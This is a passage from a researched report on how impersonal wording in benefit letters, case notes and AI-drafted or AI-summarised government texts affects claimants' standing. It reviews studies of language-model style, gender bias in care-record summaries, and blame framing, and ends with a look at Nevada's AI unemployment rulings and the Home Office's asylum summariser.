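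The paper's excerpts are more useful here than its scores. Parents appear in them by name (the researchers changed the names), and they kiss their children, bring snacks and watch parenting videos. The impersonal wording tends to leave out the caseworker instead. One caseworker wrote that "Family Preservation Services arrived at the home", naming the team rather than whoever came, and another wrote that "all three children were transported", without mentioning who drove.

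One excerpt also leaves out information about the parent. Ms Weldon, a mother on a supervised visit, "continued to talk about her issues surrounding her case", and the worker had to remind her to focus on her daughter. The worker may well have been right to do so, but a colleague who opens the file won't learn what those issues were. A count of passives or case numbers would miss this sentence because it names her and makes her the subject of an active verb.

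Sentiment software rated about 87% of the sentences neutral and 3.5% negative, so hostile language was scarce. In a later paper from the same group, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) caution against using case notes in language-processing systems because of the notes' limitations and biases.

Researchers can also count who is given duties. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, collected 366 research abstracts about generative AI in universities and looked at words such as "must" and "should" to see who bore each duty. The phrase "responsible AI" and its variants occurred 83 times, yet scholars rarely specified who was responsible for what. Poudyal treats the counts of passives and nominalisations as rough indicators, to be checked by reading. The method would suit decision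 letters, since phrases like Letter A's "Any appeal must be submitted within 28 days" impose a duty without naming who bears it.

### Fewer passives and more nouns

The rates for GPT-4o come from Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They took two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, speech and film scripts. They gave a model the first piece, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the human author's second piece. The main comparison used the 8,290 texts for which every model gave a usable answer.

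The team tested GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. Two of the Llama models were base models, and the other two were tuned, meaning they had been trained further on instructions. Software counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The table gives the human rate for some of these features and each model's rate as a percentage of the human rate.

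| Feature | People, per 1,000 tokens | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, tuned | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless passives | 7.8 | 53% | 89% | 98% |
| Nominalisations | 14.6 | 214% | 151% | 91% |
| Past participles after a noun ("the evidence requested") | 1.5 | 235% | 75% | 131% |
| Clauses opening with an "-ing" verb | 1.7 | 527% | 261% | 102% |
| "You" and other second-person pronouns | 15.7 | 52% | 81% | 110% |
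| Verbs of saying ("mention", "declare") | 6.8 | 63% | 67% | 112% |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 20% | 38% | 105% |

All four tuned models used fewer agentless passives than people, although the smaller tuned Llama used them at 96% of the human rate. GPT-4o may have replaced some of these passives with participles that follow a noun. "The evidence requested" leaves out who requested it just as "the evidence was requested" does, and GPT-4o used such participles at more than twice the human rate. Even so, it used the two forms combined less often than people did, at about 7.7 per thousand tokens compared with 9.3.

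The base models stay close to human rates, so Reinhart and colleagues concluded that the second round of training produces most of the difference. They could not determine which part of that training was responsible because the companies don't publish the details.

The count of nominalisations is much cruder than the argument about them. Biber's category covers nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, including "robustness". One of the paper's examples from Llama 3 contains "deforestation", "destruction", "pollution" and "consumption", but the sentence doesn't reduce anyone's standing. Billig's objection applies here too, because a high rate of such nouns doesn't show that anyone removed a person from the text.

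The bottom three rows are more relevant to Ms Osei. Letter B works because it contains "You told us" and "because you did not send the bank statement", and GPT-4o uses all the grammatical features of those phrases less than people do. It uses "because" only a fifth as often. That figure may overstate how rarely it gives reasons, as the count excludes "due to", and GPT-4o uses the group of words that includes "since" and "while" slightly more than people do. But "due to" usually introduces a noun, as in "due to non-receipt of evidence".

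The "-ing" clauses can have a similar effect. Here is an invented sentence in roughly the style that these counts describe:

> Following a review of your claim, your entitlement ends on 3 March, reflecting the absence of supporting documentation.

It has no passive clause and addresses her as "you", so a check for passive clauses or for a missing "you" would not flag it. It also gives her less to respond to than "the required evidence was not received", because she can't tell whether the office ever asked for the documents.

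It is uncertain how far these findings apply to decision letters. Letter A has six agentless passives in 37 words, or about 160 per thousand, which is some twenty times the human average in this corpus. Real letters are presumably less extreme, but they still differ greatly from film scripts. The researchers also trained software to recognise each model's style. It identified GPT-4o's writing with about 98% accuracy in their own collections, but accuracy fell to about 71% on scientific abstracts, where the machine-written examples came from GPT-3.5. This suggests that a model's habits depend on the kind of document.

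Officials may also write a letter themselves and ask a model to tidy it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people wrote alone with essays that involved a model, and finds half as many pronouns in the second group. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits to existing essays, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People who revised the same kind of essay typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. Letters need "you" more than essays do, so models may keep it more often. But an official who runs Letter B through such a tool should check that "You told us" is still there.

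### Mr Smith and the text about Mrs Smith

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested models on real official records. Social workers at a London local authority had written these short descriptions of older people's care needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman selected descriptions of 200 to 500 words and excluded any whose meaning would change with the person's gender, such as records of a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3 corrected the spelling, then wrote a second version of each description with the person's gender swapped, for example changing Mrs Smith to Mr Smith. Rickman kept the 617 pairs in which both versions had the same number of sentences and, excluding gendered words like "woman", the same number of words.

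In this counterfactual test, the two inputs differ only in gender, so any consistent difference in the summaries must come from the model. Rickman ran BART and T5, both from 2019, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024. Each model summarised every portrait at six length settings, producing 3,702 summaries of men and 3,702 of women.

Gemma's summaries used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. This was because Gemma more often opened a woman's summary with "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while in the man's version it wrote that Mr Smith has care needs. It also used "describe" 3,295 times for women and 1,764 times for men, with similar gaps for "highlight" and "mention".

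The man's opening describes him, while the woman's describes a document and would be true of nearly any care record, whatever her needs were. It is in effect boilerplate that the model added. The file takes Mrs Smith's place, as the case number takes Ms Osei's in Letter A, even though the sentence is active, polite and includes Mrs Smith's name.

The wording may be defensible, since attributing a statement to its source can be fairer than asserting it, particularly when the person might dispute it. "The note records that she refused care" is more cautious than "She refused care". But attribution is only useful if the information follows, and Gemma's summaries of women often left it out. One man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary of an otherwise identical woman mentioned her "healthcare journey" and "subsequent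 health complications". Another man had a "complex medical history", while his counterpart was "a 78-year-old lady living alone in a town house".

The word counts suggest that these examples reflect a wider pattern. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. Terms for physical and mental health were also more frequent for men. Rickman checked whether the model had invented illnesses for the men by searching all the summaries for 54 medical terms. Only 18 of roughly 1.6 million possible cases were invented, so the model was instead leaving things out of the women's summaries.

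The summaries that omitted more were also more positive in tone by both sentiment measures Rickman used. An office that graded summaries by how favourable they sounded would therefore have preferred these.

Rickman's analysis mostly concerns the gap between men and women, but the totals also matter here. Gemma used the word "text" 2,726 times in 3,702 summaries of men, so the word was common in men's summaries too, although some may contain it more than once. A model that wrote "The text describes" about everybody would pass a test for gender bias but give people less standing. Llama 3 showed no significant gender gap on any of Rickman's measures, which is good evidence that the gap is avoidable, but both versions of a summary could still leave the person out.

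The older models sometimes included a man's reason but omitted a woman's. In one pair, T5 described the man as "reluctant to accept" a cream for a rash, but wrote that the woman "occasionally refuses care" and was abusive. In a pair from BART, dementia affected the man's ability to express his "views and wishes" and the woman's "emotional" wellbeing. Rickman chose these pairs because the two versions differed sharply in sentiment, so they show that such differences can occur, but not how often.

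The study has clear limits. The portraits were much shorter than a full care file, which may cover decades, and they came from one authority. Gemma and Llama 3 were small versions with seven and eight billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), and the field has advanced a lot since 2024. Each run also involves some chance, although around 400 artificial case notes gave similar results. Llama 3 prepared the inputs as well as summarising them, which is a reason to be a little cautious about its clean record. Rickman also cites research in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias when summarising Wikipedia articles.

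Newer models may still favour sentences like "the text describes". Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, compared nine frontier and near-frontier models with human writers. All nine more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally belong to living ones, and "the text describes" and "the evidence fails to demonstrate" are plausibly examples. Most also stacked more nouns together. The researchers suspect that training for mathematics and programming rewards packing information densely. When they trained a model with a penalty for length, its language became less like human writing. This is probably relevant to officials who want short summaries, though the experiment tested training for brevity, which is different from asking for it in an instruction.

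### Emails that are formal and warm

Grammar does not settle whether a letter sounds cold, and the evidence on tone comes from office emails. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a human resources officer at an invented company. Players write difficult emails in five scenarios, such as refusing a new employee a private office or telling a new father that he can no longer work from home. The researchers collected over 600 emails, including some written by people, some written by models, and some written by people and then rewritten by models.

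Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each paragraph from 1 to 7 for empathy and for formality, and the researchers averaged the scores for each email. The models' emails mostly scored high on both. People's emails varied far more, and some were both rude and casual, including one that read in full "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem". Few emails by people or models combined high formality with low empathy, as Letter A does.

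Rewriting made people's emails similarly formal and warm, and those that started furthest from that style changed most. One player told the new father that the company was "very rigid" and would not take special circumstances into account, "like the ones that you clearly have". The email is dreadful, but he learns from it that the company knew his reasons and was ignoring them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, rewrote it to open by congratulating him on his newborn son and acknowledging that balancing work and family can be hard. The email's empathy score rose by five points.

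The experiment probably exaggerates how warm models are without instructions about tone. The first scenario asks for "a warm, professional email", so the models were partly following instructions. The human writers were playing a game, and some were annoyed after repeated failures, whereas officials refuse requests as part of their job. The check on the scoring is also weak, because two people rated only four emails alongside the model and the paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for their agreement.

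Its findings about models as judges are relevant to any office that uses a model to grade its letters. In three of the five scenarios, when strong and weak judge models disagreed about an email, the strong ones tended to favour the version that scored higher for tact. In two of those three, emails lose marks for tact if they are too specific. That may be sensible when coaxing an employee back to the office, but a claimant needs to know exactly which document is missing, and a judge model with those preferences might mark down the letter that tells her.

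### Coldness, warmth and templates

On this evidence, a model given only a light instruction is more likely to produce Letter C than Letter A. Reinhart's annotated reading list, *llm style*, describes two studies of other kinds of writing that add some support. Mansfield and colleagues (2026) found more expressions of approval and admiration in GPT-4o's text than in text by human writers. Mak and Walasek (2025) studied 4,820 reports by British psychology students and found that nominalisations rose sharply and the tone became more positive as words typical of ChatGPT spread, so warm wording and heavy use of nominalisations can occur together.

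But warmth varies between models. Mansfield and colleagues found that the emotions in GPT-5's writing were flatter than in people's. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) measured how far models depart from human style. According to the reading list, it found large differences between models and a much poorer match in Czech than in English, so an office in Prague or Helsinki can't rely on English results.

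Perhaps the more dependable finding is that models make writing styles more alike. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary, reports that Sourati and colleagues found this effect in an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, and that the overall meaning did not change. This is mildly reassuring about rewriting, but a rewrite could remove every reason from Ms Osei's letter and still keep its overall meaning, that her benefit has stopped. If every letter is equally sympathetic, recipients also can't take sympathy as a sign that anyone has read their file.

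An office can override these defaults, though some methods work better than others. Reinhart and colleagues gave each model 500 words of a human author's prose and asked for the same style, but the grammar still drifted. Nguyen and colleagues had more success with tone. They asked Qwen 3 to rewrite emails with the lowest scores for empathy and formality. The model failed with the instruction alone but got closer when they added examples of blunt human emails. Further training works better still. Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained models on a collection of tweets, which greatly reduced the differences from human writing.

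The results would depend on which letters an office used as examples. A benefit office that trained a model on its archive could well bring back passives that GPT-4o otherwise avoids, such as "the case will be closed". Fixed templates can do the same more directly, because the model cannot change sentences that a lawyer has already written. If the model writes only the opening paragraph, recipients may get two sentences of sympathy followed by the wording of Letter A.

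A template could instead require a section headed "What you told us and why we did not accept it". Ms Osei would then get something close to Letter B if her call of 10 February had been recorded in her file. Otherwise, the section could be filled with a generic sentence such as "We have carefully considered everything you told us".

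## How wording changes what readers think and do

In experiments, wording has changed how much readers blamed someone, what penalty they thought fair and, in one case, how junior doctors planned to treat a patient's pain. None of the experiments used a benefit letter or an asylum file, and they tested different kinds of reader. An official reads Ms Osei's case note to decide what to do about her, while she reads her letter to find out what has happened and what she can do about it, so wording that sways one of them may not affect the other.

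### Blame goes to whoever the sentence names

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a short story about a diner whose napkin caught fire on a candle. Half read that she "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth, and the rest read that "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. Students who read the first version blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about half a standard deviation) and thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689).

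In a second study, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had given the diner. Those who read a story naming her as the cause still made her pay $153 more than the other students did. A third study asked 589 people online about the 2004 Super Bowl show that ended with Janet Jackson's breast exposed on television. On average, people who read that Justin Timberlake tore her costume proposed fining him 53% more than people who read that the costume tore. The difference held even among those who watched the video, although more than half of all proposed fines were zero.

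Both versions of each story use active verbs, and Fausey and Boroditsky point out that they were not testing the passive. Their result therefore bears more on "Your entitlement ended on 3 March" than on "Your claim was refused". The result may also depend on the language. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two studies and got the same results in English, but in Croatian the effect on blame was smaller and there was none on financial liability.

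This effect complicates the case for mentioning recipients in officials' sentences. "The claimant did not send the payslip" mentions Ms Osei, unlike "payslip not received", but it might also lead a colleague or a tribunal member to blame her more. The effect may not carry over, because failing to send something is a different kind of act from toppling a candle. Still, an office that changed the grammar without adding her explanation could leave her worse off. "She could not send the payslip because her employer had closed" mentions her and also gives the reader a reason not to blame her.

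Officials often describe a case themselves before deciding it. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event, described it in their own words and said how much the person involved should pay for the damage. Those who wrote that the person did it, rather than that it happened, tended to ask for more money. They may have judged the person before choosing their words, since participants who thought the act was intentional were also more likely to write that the person did it.

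### Readers who know who acted and still blame them less

The best test of the passive voice comes from *Officer-Involved*, a study of American television news. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) gave 2,402 American adults a five-sentence story about a police killing, based on a real case. Each reader saw one of four wordings: a police officer killed the man, the man "was killed by a police officer", he was killed "in an officer-involved shooting", or he died in an officer-involved shooting. Some versions also included a report that the man was armed.

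The passive that mentioned the officer made no significant difference to how readers judged the killing. The two wordings that didn't explicitly say who killed the man cut the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by nine percentage points, or 13%, and reduced support for legal penalties by 8%. Telling readers that the man was armed also cut the share by nine points, but it reduced support for legal penalties by 22%. Pullum's complaint that critics blame the passive for other people's evasions looks fair on this evidence, because readers' judgments depended on whether the sentence said who did the killing.

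At the end, the researchers asked everyone to retell the story. Assistants who did not know which version each person had read then classified half of the retellings. The table gives approximate shares.

| Wording the reader saw | Said that an officer killed or shot the man | Used the active voice | Named no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer killed him | 92% | 73% | 7% |
| He was killed by an officer | 91% | 59% | 9% |
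| He was killed in an officer-involved shooting | 90% | 46% | 19% |
| He died in an officer-involved shooting | 76% | 38% | 29% |

People who read the third wording knew who had killed the man about as well as people who read the first. Moreno-Medina and colleagues infer that this wording affected readers' response to the facts more than their understanding of them. That weakens a common defence of agentless passives, that everyone can tell who acted. A complaints reviewer who reads "entitlement has been terminated" may hold the housing office a little less responsible than one who reads "I stopped her benefit".

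Readers also copied the grammar they had seen a few minutes earlier. Officials who condense a colleague's note probably do the same, and the next official then reads their version. In the news data, vaguer statements about shootings from six police departments also tended to go with vaguer television coverage. This is only a correlation, but reporters, like caseworkers, often have little besides the official account to work from.

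A police killing is very different from a housing benefit decision, and it probably provokes stronger feelings for the wording to soften. The third and fourth wordings also contain the noun phrase "officer-involved shooting", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the agentless passive from that of nominalisation. Its main questions were about the officer and the police, not the man who died.

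### A hospital note and the next doctor

In a 2018 experiment, Anna Goddu and colleagues wrote two versions of a hospital note and gave one or the other to each of 413 medical students and junior doctors at an American teaching hospital. Both versions described an invented 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. *Beyond Words*, an essay on teaching medical students to write records, now recommends the two notes as a classroom exercise.

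The two notes contained the same medical facts about the patient. In the harsher note, his pain was "still a 10", he refused his oxygen mask and he had been hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's. In the neutral note, he still had 10/10 pain and was not tolerating the mask. On a scale of attitudes to the patient from 7 to 35, readers of the harsher note scored 20.3 and readers of the neutral one scored 25.1. The junior doctors, about 180 of the 413 readers, also chose his pain treatment. On a scale from 2 to 7, where higher numbers mean stronger treatment, they averaged 4.7 after the harsher note and 5.3 after the neutral one.

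Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to the situation of an official reading a case note. The readers were professionals, or nearly so, deciding what to do for somebody based on a colleague's record. But the notes differed in about 20 places, and the harsher one used openly stigmatising details taken from real records. The experiment doesn't show what effect a case number or an agentless passive would have. The word "refuses" also adds to the note's harshness, just as "refused" could count against the mother in the child-welfare notes.

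Of those who read the harsher note, 45% thought the doctor who wrote it had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient. If so many professionals see nothing wrong with those remarks, they are unlikely to notice that an explanation is missing from a note without any such remarks.

Readers also disagreed about quotation. Some thought that quoting the patient showed sympathy, while others took the quotation marks as a hint that he was poor or making things up. *Beyond Words* similarly points out that the phrase "stating he has 10/10 pain" turns the pain from a fact into somebody's possibly doubtful account. "Says employer shut", in the short case note an official might write after Ms Osei's call, has the same weakness. She needs the note to record that she gave an explanation, but a suspicious colleague may read doubt into "says". An official who has checked that the employer closed should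 write that it closed.

### Why formal letters get more replies

*The Formality Effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2023) reports three field trials in which American public bodies sent people either a formal or an informal letter, chosen at random. The result seems to favour Letter A.

| What the letter invited people to do | People in the trial | Response to the informal letter | Gain from the formal letter |
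|---|---|---|---|
| Register as a local, minority-owned or woman-owned business | 10,000 | 7.3% | 1.9 points |
| Join a city ambulance scheme | 35,172 | 1.8% | 0.8 points |
| Visit a website about a Californian tax credit | 20,000 | 2.8% | 0.8 points |

Few experts predicted this result. When the researchers showed the pairs of letters to 351 academics, officials and other professionals, at least 84% expected the informal letter in each pair to work better. Arispe Tejada and Marino Fages later reran the calculations in *A Comment on "The formality effect"* (2025) and got the same main results, with some variation by age, education and gender.

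These trials mostly changed how the letters looked, so they are weak evidence for impersonal wording, although a housing manager could reasonably take the higher response to formal letters as a defence of it. The tax credit letters had the same words, either in plain black and white or with coloured banners and boxes, and the ambulance letters had nearly the same words. Only the business trial changed the language much. Its formal letter began "Dear Business Owner", while the informal one used the owner's name where possible. More people acted on the formal letter, but it was also about twice as long and had no red boxes, so we can't tell what effect leaving out the name had.

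All three letters were also invitations. The sender wanted a reply, and presumably some of the recipients wanted to give one. After a refusal, the most important reply is a challenge, which the office may not want. Even a response to an invitation may not lead to a claim. More people visited the tax credit website after the formal letter, but none of the letters in that series of trials had a meaningful effect on how many people claimed the credit.

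A stronger argument for formal letters is that people find them more credible. In a further online experiment, 1,189 people each saw one of the letters from the trials. Of those who saw an informal letter, 52% thought it came from the government, and the share was 21 percentage points higher for the formal letters. People also rated the formal letters as more credible, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and were less inclined to think they were a scam. A claimant who bins a real decision letter as a scam may miss the 28-day deadline for an appeal. But an office can make Letter B look official by printing it in black type under its usual letterhead, and still include what Ms Osei said.

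Linos and colleagues leave the question of whether recipients feel respected to future research. People may answer a letter because they trust it, because it seems important or because it frightens them, and the response rate alone doesn't show which.

### Dread of the brown envelope

Some recipients are afraid of a letter before they read it. In 2011, Garthwaite interviewed 25 long-term sickness benefit recipients in north-east England for *Fear of the Brown Envelope*. Shaun, who had broken vertebrae in a building-site accident, said he panicked "when any of the brown envelopes come through the door". He dreaded a reassessment that would find him fit for work, and a letter's wording cannot explain fear that begins before it is opened. Terry, who was waiting for the result of his own assessment, was talking about the whole process, not a reference number on a letter, when he complained that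 "the system doesn't care about you, you're just a number".

That fear continued after the benefits these people were on had ended. According to research for the charity Turn2us, reported in The Independent, 80% of people on Personal Independence Payment (PIP, a British disability benefit) live in fear of losing it. Better wording would do little for most of them. But the fear might affect response rates by making some people reply at once and others leave the letter unopened.

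DWP's *Understanding PIP Applicant Experiences* (2025) describes how some applicants reacted to refusal letters. A research firm followed 40 PIP applicants with mental health conditions or neurodivergence and interviewed 31 of them a second time, by which point about half of the 31 had received a decision. Those who were awarded nothing often felt that the assessor had misunderstood or misrepresented them. One woman was so angry that she shredded the letter. A man who had read his scores concluded that the assessors rejected his case on nearly every measure and that an appeal was not worth his time, so his dissatisfaction would not appear in appeal figures.

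The researchers suggest making the letters less formal and "officious", and give "I have decided" as an example of the wording they would change. This complicates the case against the passive, because the phrase is active, uses the first person and identifies who decided. Letter B begins in much the same way. "I" may be welcome from a caseworker the applicant has met but grating from a stranger who controls the money. In the same passage, the researchers also propose making the criteria clearer and routinely sending applicants the assessor's report. Whatever pronoun the letter used, those changes would give a refused applicant something to respond to.

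Two other complaints in the study concern boilerplate and impersonality more directly. Applicants found the department's text-message updates generic and automated. The messages told them so little about their own case that many felt they had to ring the helpline, which was an ordeal for people who find phone calls with strangers stressful. A man who received a full award described PIP as "too impersonal, too many different people, too much bureaucracy". He contrasted it with his hospital, where he could phone his specialist directly. He had no refusal to resent, although he may have spoken before he knew the outcome. He wanted a person he could reach, which rewording a letter would not provide.

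The firm chose these applicants because they were prone to anxiety, and interviews cannot establish how common a reaction is. The interviews can still help researchers decide what an experiment should measure. The formality trials would not detect anger, resignation or the sense of having been misrepresented.

### Sympathy from a machine

Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, come closer to measuring respect. They asked 220 citizens and 214 civil servants in China to rate written messages with and without changes by an AI tool. Citizens found the modified government replies more trustworthy and empathetic. Civil servants, who rated messages from citizens, found the modified ones clearer, more respectful and easier to handle. Results were inconsistent on whether the messages conveyed urgency and emotion.

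So recipients may well like how a drafting system changes an official's prose. But the study covered enquiries, service requests, complaints, suggestions and emergencies, not decisions to refuse or stop payments, and its participants judged imagined exchanges. Polishing the messages that citizens send also carries a risk, as Zhang and Nie acknowledge, because an unpolished message can contain real signs of urgency or grievance. A claimant who runs her explanation through the same kind of tool may sound less desperate than she is.

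Experiments on machine-written sympathy mostly concern personal advice. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated relationship advice written by people or by AI, under labels that were sometimes false. Overall, they preferred the AI's advice and thought it showed more understanding and more desire to help, whichever label it carried. The study did not find an advantage for the AI in emotional empathy, which means sharing the other person's feelings. The finding about labels is uncertain because 31% of participants failed a check on what they remembered of the task, and many of them may not have noticed who was said to have written the advice.

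*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites earlier research which found that labels do matter. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI can help people feel heard, but that an AI label weakens the effect. In a study by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), people chose to receive empathy from a human even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. These two findings are compatible with the newer one if people judge the words and the act of sending them by different standards.

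Letter C is a harder case than any of these because the office that says it is sorry for Ms Osei is also the one that stopped her benefit, whereas someone who gives relationship advice did not end the relationship. If she likes the first two sentences and then learns that software wrote them, she may feel that the office couldn't be bothered to be sorry itself. Or she may not care, as long as she can find out why the money stopped. Experiments on personal advice can't settle which reaction she would have.

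In the experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), participants who read about the practical benefits of AI for routine government work trusted government more, but felt less in control, than participants who read about work done only by people. A recipient could therefore think well of an office's new system and still feel less able to influence what it does to her. That feeling is closer to a loss of standing than a low warmth rating is.

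### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied the case numbers, agentless passives, processing verbs and boilerplate in a benefit or immigration decision, though such an experiment would not be difficult to run.

The first stage could use volunteers who have claimed benefits. Each would hear Ms Osei's story, including her call of 10 February, imagine being her and read one letter. Software would assemble the letter from five switches:

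- her name or a case number
- an official who acts or an agentless passive
- an exact verb or a processing verb
- a stock sentence about careful consideration, or none
- the office's answer to her explanation, or none

Five switches with two settings each give 32 different letters. The trial would still be affordable, because half of the readers see each setting of every switch, so the same people can test all five. It needs about 390 readers per setting, or 780 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting whether one switch changes the effect of another by that amount, for instance whether passives do more harm when the reasons are missing, takes about four times as many readers.

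The volunteers would rate how credible the letter was and, separately, how respectfully it treated them. They would then write why the office stopped the benefit and what they could say or send in reply. A marker can score those answers as right or wrong, which makes them better evidence about standing than any rating. Judging by Letter D, which is cold but answers her explanation, the fifth switch should matter far more than the other four. If the style switches make a clear difference even when the letter gives the reasons, impersonal wording does more harm than Letter D suggests. The researchers could also tell another group that AI had drafted their letter, as long as they checked that people noticed.

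Testing the effect on officials requires a different experiment. Experienced caseworkers would each read Ms Osei's file with one of three case notes. Two would contain the same facts, one in personal wording and the other in impersonal wording, and the third would leave out her explanation. The caseworkers would decide whether to ring her or accept late evidence, then summarise the file for a colleague. Comparing responses to the first two notes would show the effect of grammar alone, and responses to the third would show the effect of the omission. The summaries would show how much of either effect is passed on.

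A trial with real decisions would need more care, because it would be wrong to withhold reasons from claimants at random. Every letter would have to state the reasons for the decision and the right of appeal, so only the style could vary. The office could count how many people challenged their decision, but a letter that merely annoys people may also produce more challenges. A better measure would be how many challenges addressed the actual reason for the decision, and how many of those succeeded.

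## What is known about AI drafting in welfare and immigration offices

Nevada's unemployment appeals office has come closest to letting a language model write an entire welfare decision. Its tool drafts the ruling and recommends the outcome. The Home Office and Canada's immigration department use AI earlier in the process, to summarise files for the officials who decide. Other offices use software to sort claims or detect signs of fraud. Ms Osei could lose her benefit because of a fraud score, but the score can't misrepresent her the way a summary or a ruling can, because it doesn't describe her.

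| System | What the model produces | Who checks it | What the published tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada's unemployment appeals tool | A draft ruling | The referee who heard the appeal | Whether state workers thought the decision correct |
| Home Office asylum summariser | A summary of the interview | The caseworker, while specialists check a small sample | Time, accuracy, users' confidence and decision quality |
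| Tools at Canada's immigration department | Summaries for officers, and possibly more | An officer | Unknown |
| Department for Education's Correspondence Drafter | A draft reply to a general enquiry | The official who sends it | Match with expected answers |
| Canadian child-welfare study | Labels on existing case notes | Researchers | Match with the researchers' own labels |

None of the published results for the tools that write prose include a measure of how the text represents the person it is about.

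The table is probably incomplete, because governments don't disclose all the AI systems they use. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told WIRED that her team had found 11 high-risk AI systems in use across the British government but missing from its public register. Two of them were the Home Office's asylum tools.

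### Nevada's draft rulings

People in Nevada who lose an unemployment claim can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and issues a written decision within 30 days. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the state's employment agency would start using a Google-run tool within weeks. The tool reviews the material from the hearing, checks it against Nevada law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* had earlier described the tool as recommending whether to approve, deny or modify the claim.

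Officials expect the tool to produce a draft in 5 minutes, but the referee's review can add another 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, an appeal takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A simple appeal could therefore take longer with the tool, and the main savings would come from long hearings with many witnesses.

The contract with Google requires that 90% of the tool's decisions be correct, as judged by state workers. When the agency tested the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to use all the documents in the appeal. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, told The Nevada Independent that it had fixed both problems.

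This kind of standard measures outcomes. If Ms Osei's case went through such a system and the law did require the bank statement, a ruling that upheld the end of her benefit without mentioning her call of 10 February would count as a success. The failure to use every document matters more to her standing, because the unused document might be the claimant's own evidence. It is also harder for a referee to catch than a wrong citation, because nothing in the draft looks wrong.

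Nevada's referees have one important advantage in checking drafts: they heard the claimant in person, so they may remember an explanation that the draft leaves out. Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, made this point in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), saying that referees "know what they're looking for". But he estimated that the check takes three to five minutes, after hearings that can last five hours. A referee cannot reread much of a transcript in that time, so the check would depend almost entirely on memory.

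It is unclear when the tool went into use. In May 2025 Stanfield spoke as though referees already relied on it, but ten months later the agency was still preparing to release it because it had not been accurate enough. Stanfield may have been describing trials. Later in the spring of 2026, *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, treated the tool as already in use. The agency does not appear to have published results from live use since then.

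Driscoll expects referees to defer to the drafts, partly because a referee who keeps rejecting them slows down an expensive system that the agency's director has publicly supported. This is plausible, but there are no figures yet on how often referees change a draft. Delay also harms claimants. Stanfield recalled an appeals backlog of more than 40,000 cases during the pandemic, and someone with no income may prefer a quick, impersonal ruling to a thoughtful one months later. But that backlog had largely cleared by the time the agency announced the release, so speed is a weaker reason for using the tool now.

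Claimants cannot refuse to have the tool handle their appeal, and it is unclear, according to Driscoll, whether the agency will tell them it is being used. A claimant who doesn't know that software wrote the first draft has no particular reason to ask whether the referee read her evidence or only the draft's summary of it.

### How the Home Office tested its interview summaries

In 2024, the Home Office tested its Asylum Case Summarisation tool in two decision-making units. For the first eight weeks, 60 decision-makers worked with summaries and 15 without. In a second eight-week phase, 45 worked with summaries and 15 without. Participants logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. The Home Office chose the units because they were available and did not report assigning people to the groups at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

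Decision-makers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. Officials must still read all the evidence. Some users said a summary refreshed their memory of a case, which could well save time for people returning to a transcript after a break, even if they skipped nothing. Others may have skimmed the transcript because they had read the summary, which would mean they read less of what applicants had told them. The evaluation provides no way to separate the two explanations.

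Specialists read every summary before it reached a decision-maker and removed 9% of them because they were inaccurate or lacked information. Even after that screening, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries' content, though the usable survey had only 26 responses, so this figure probably represents six people. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information.

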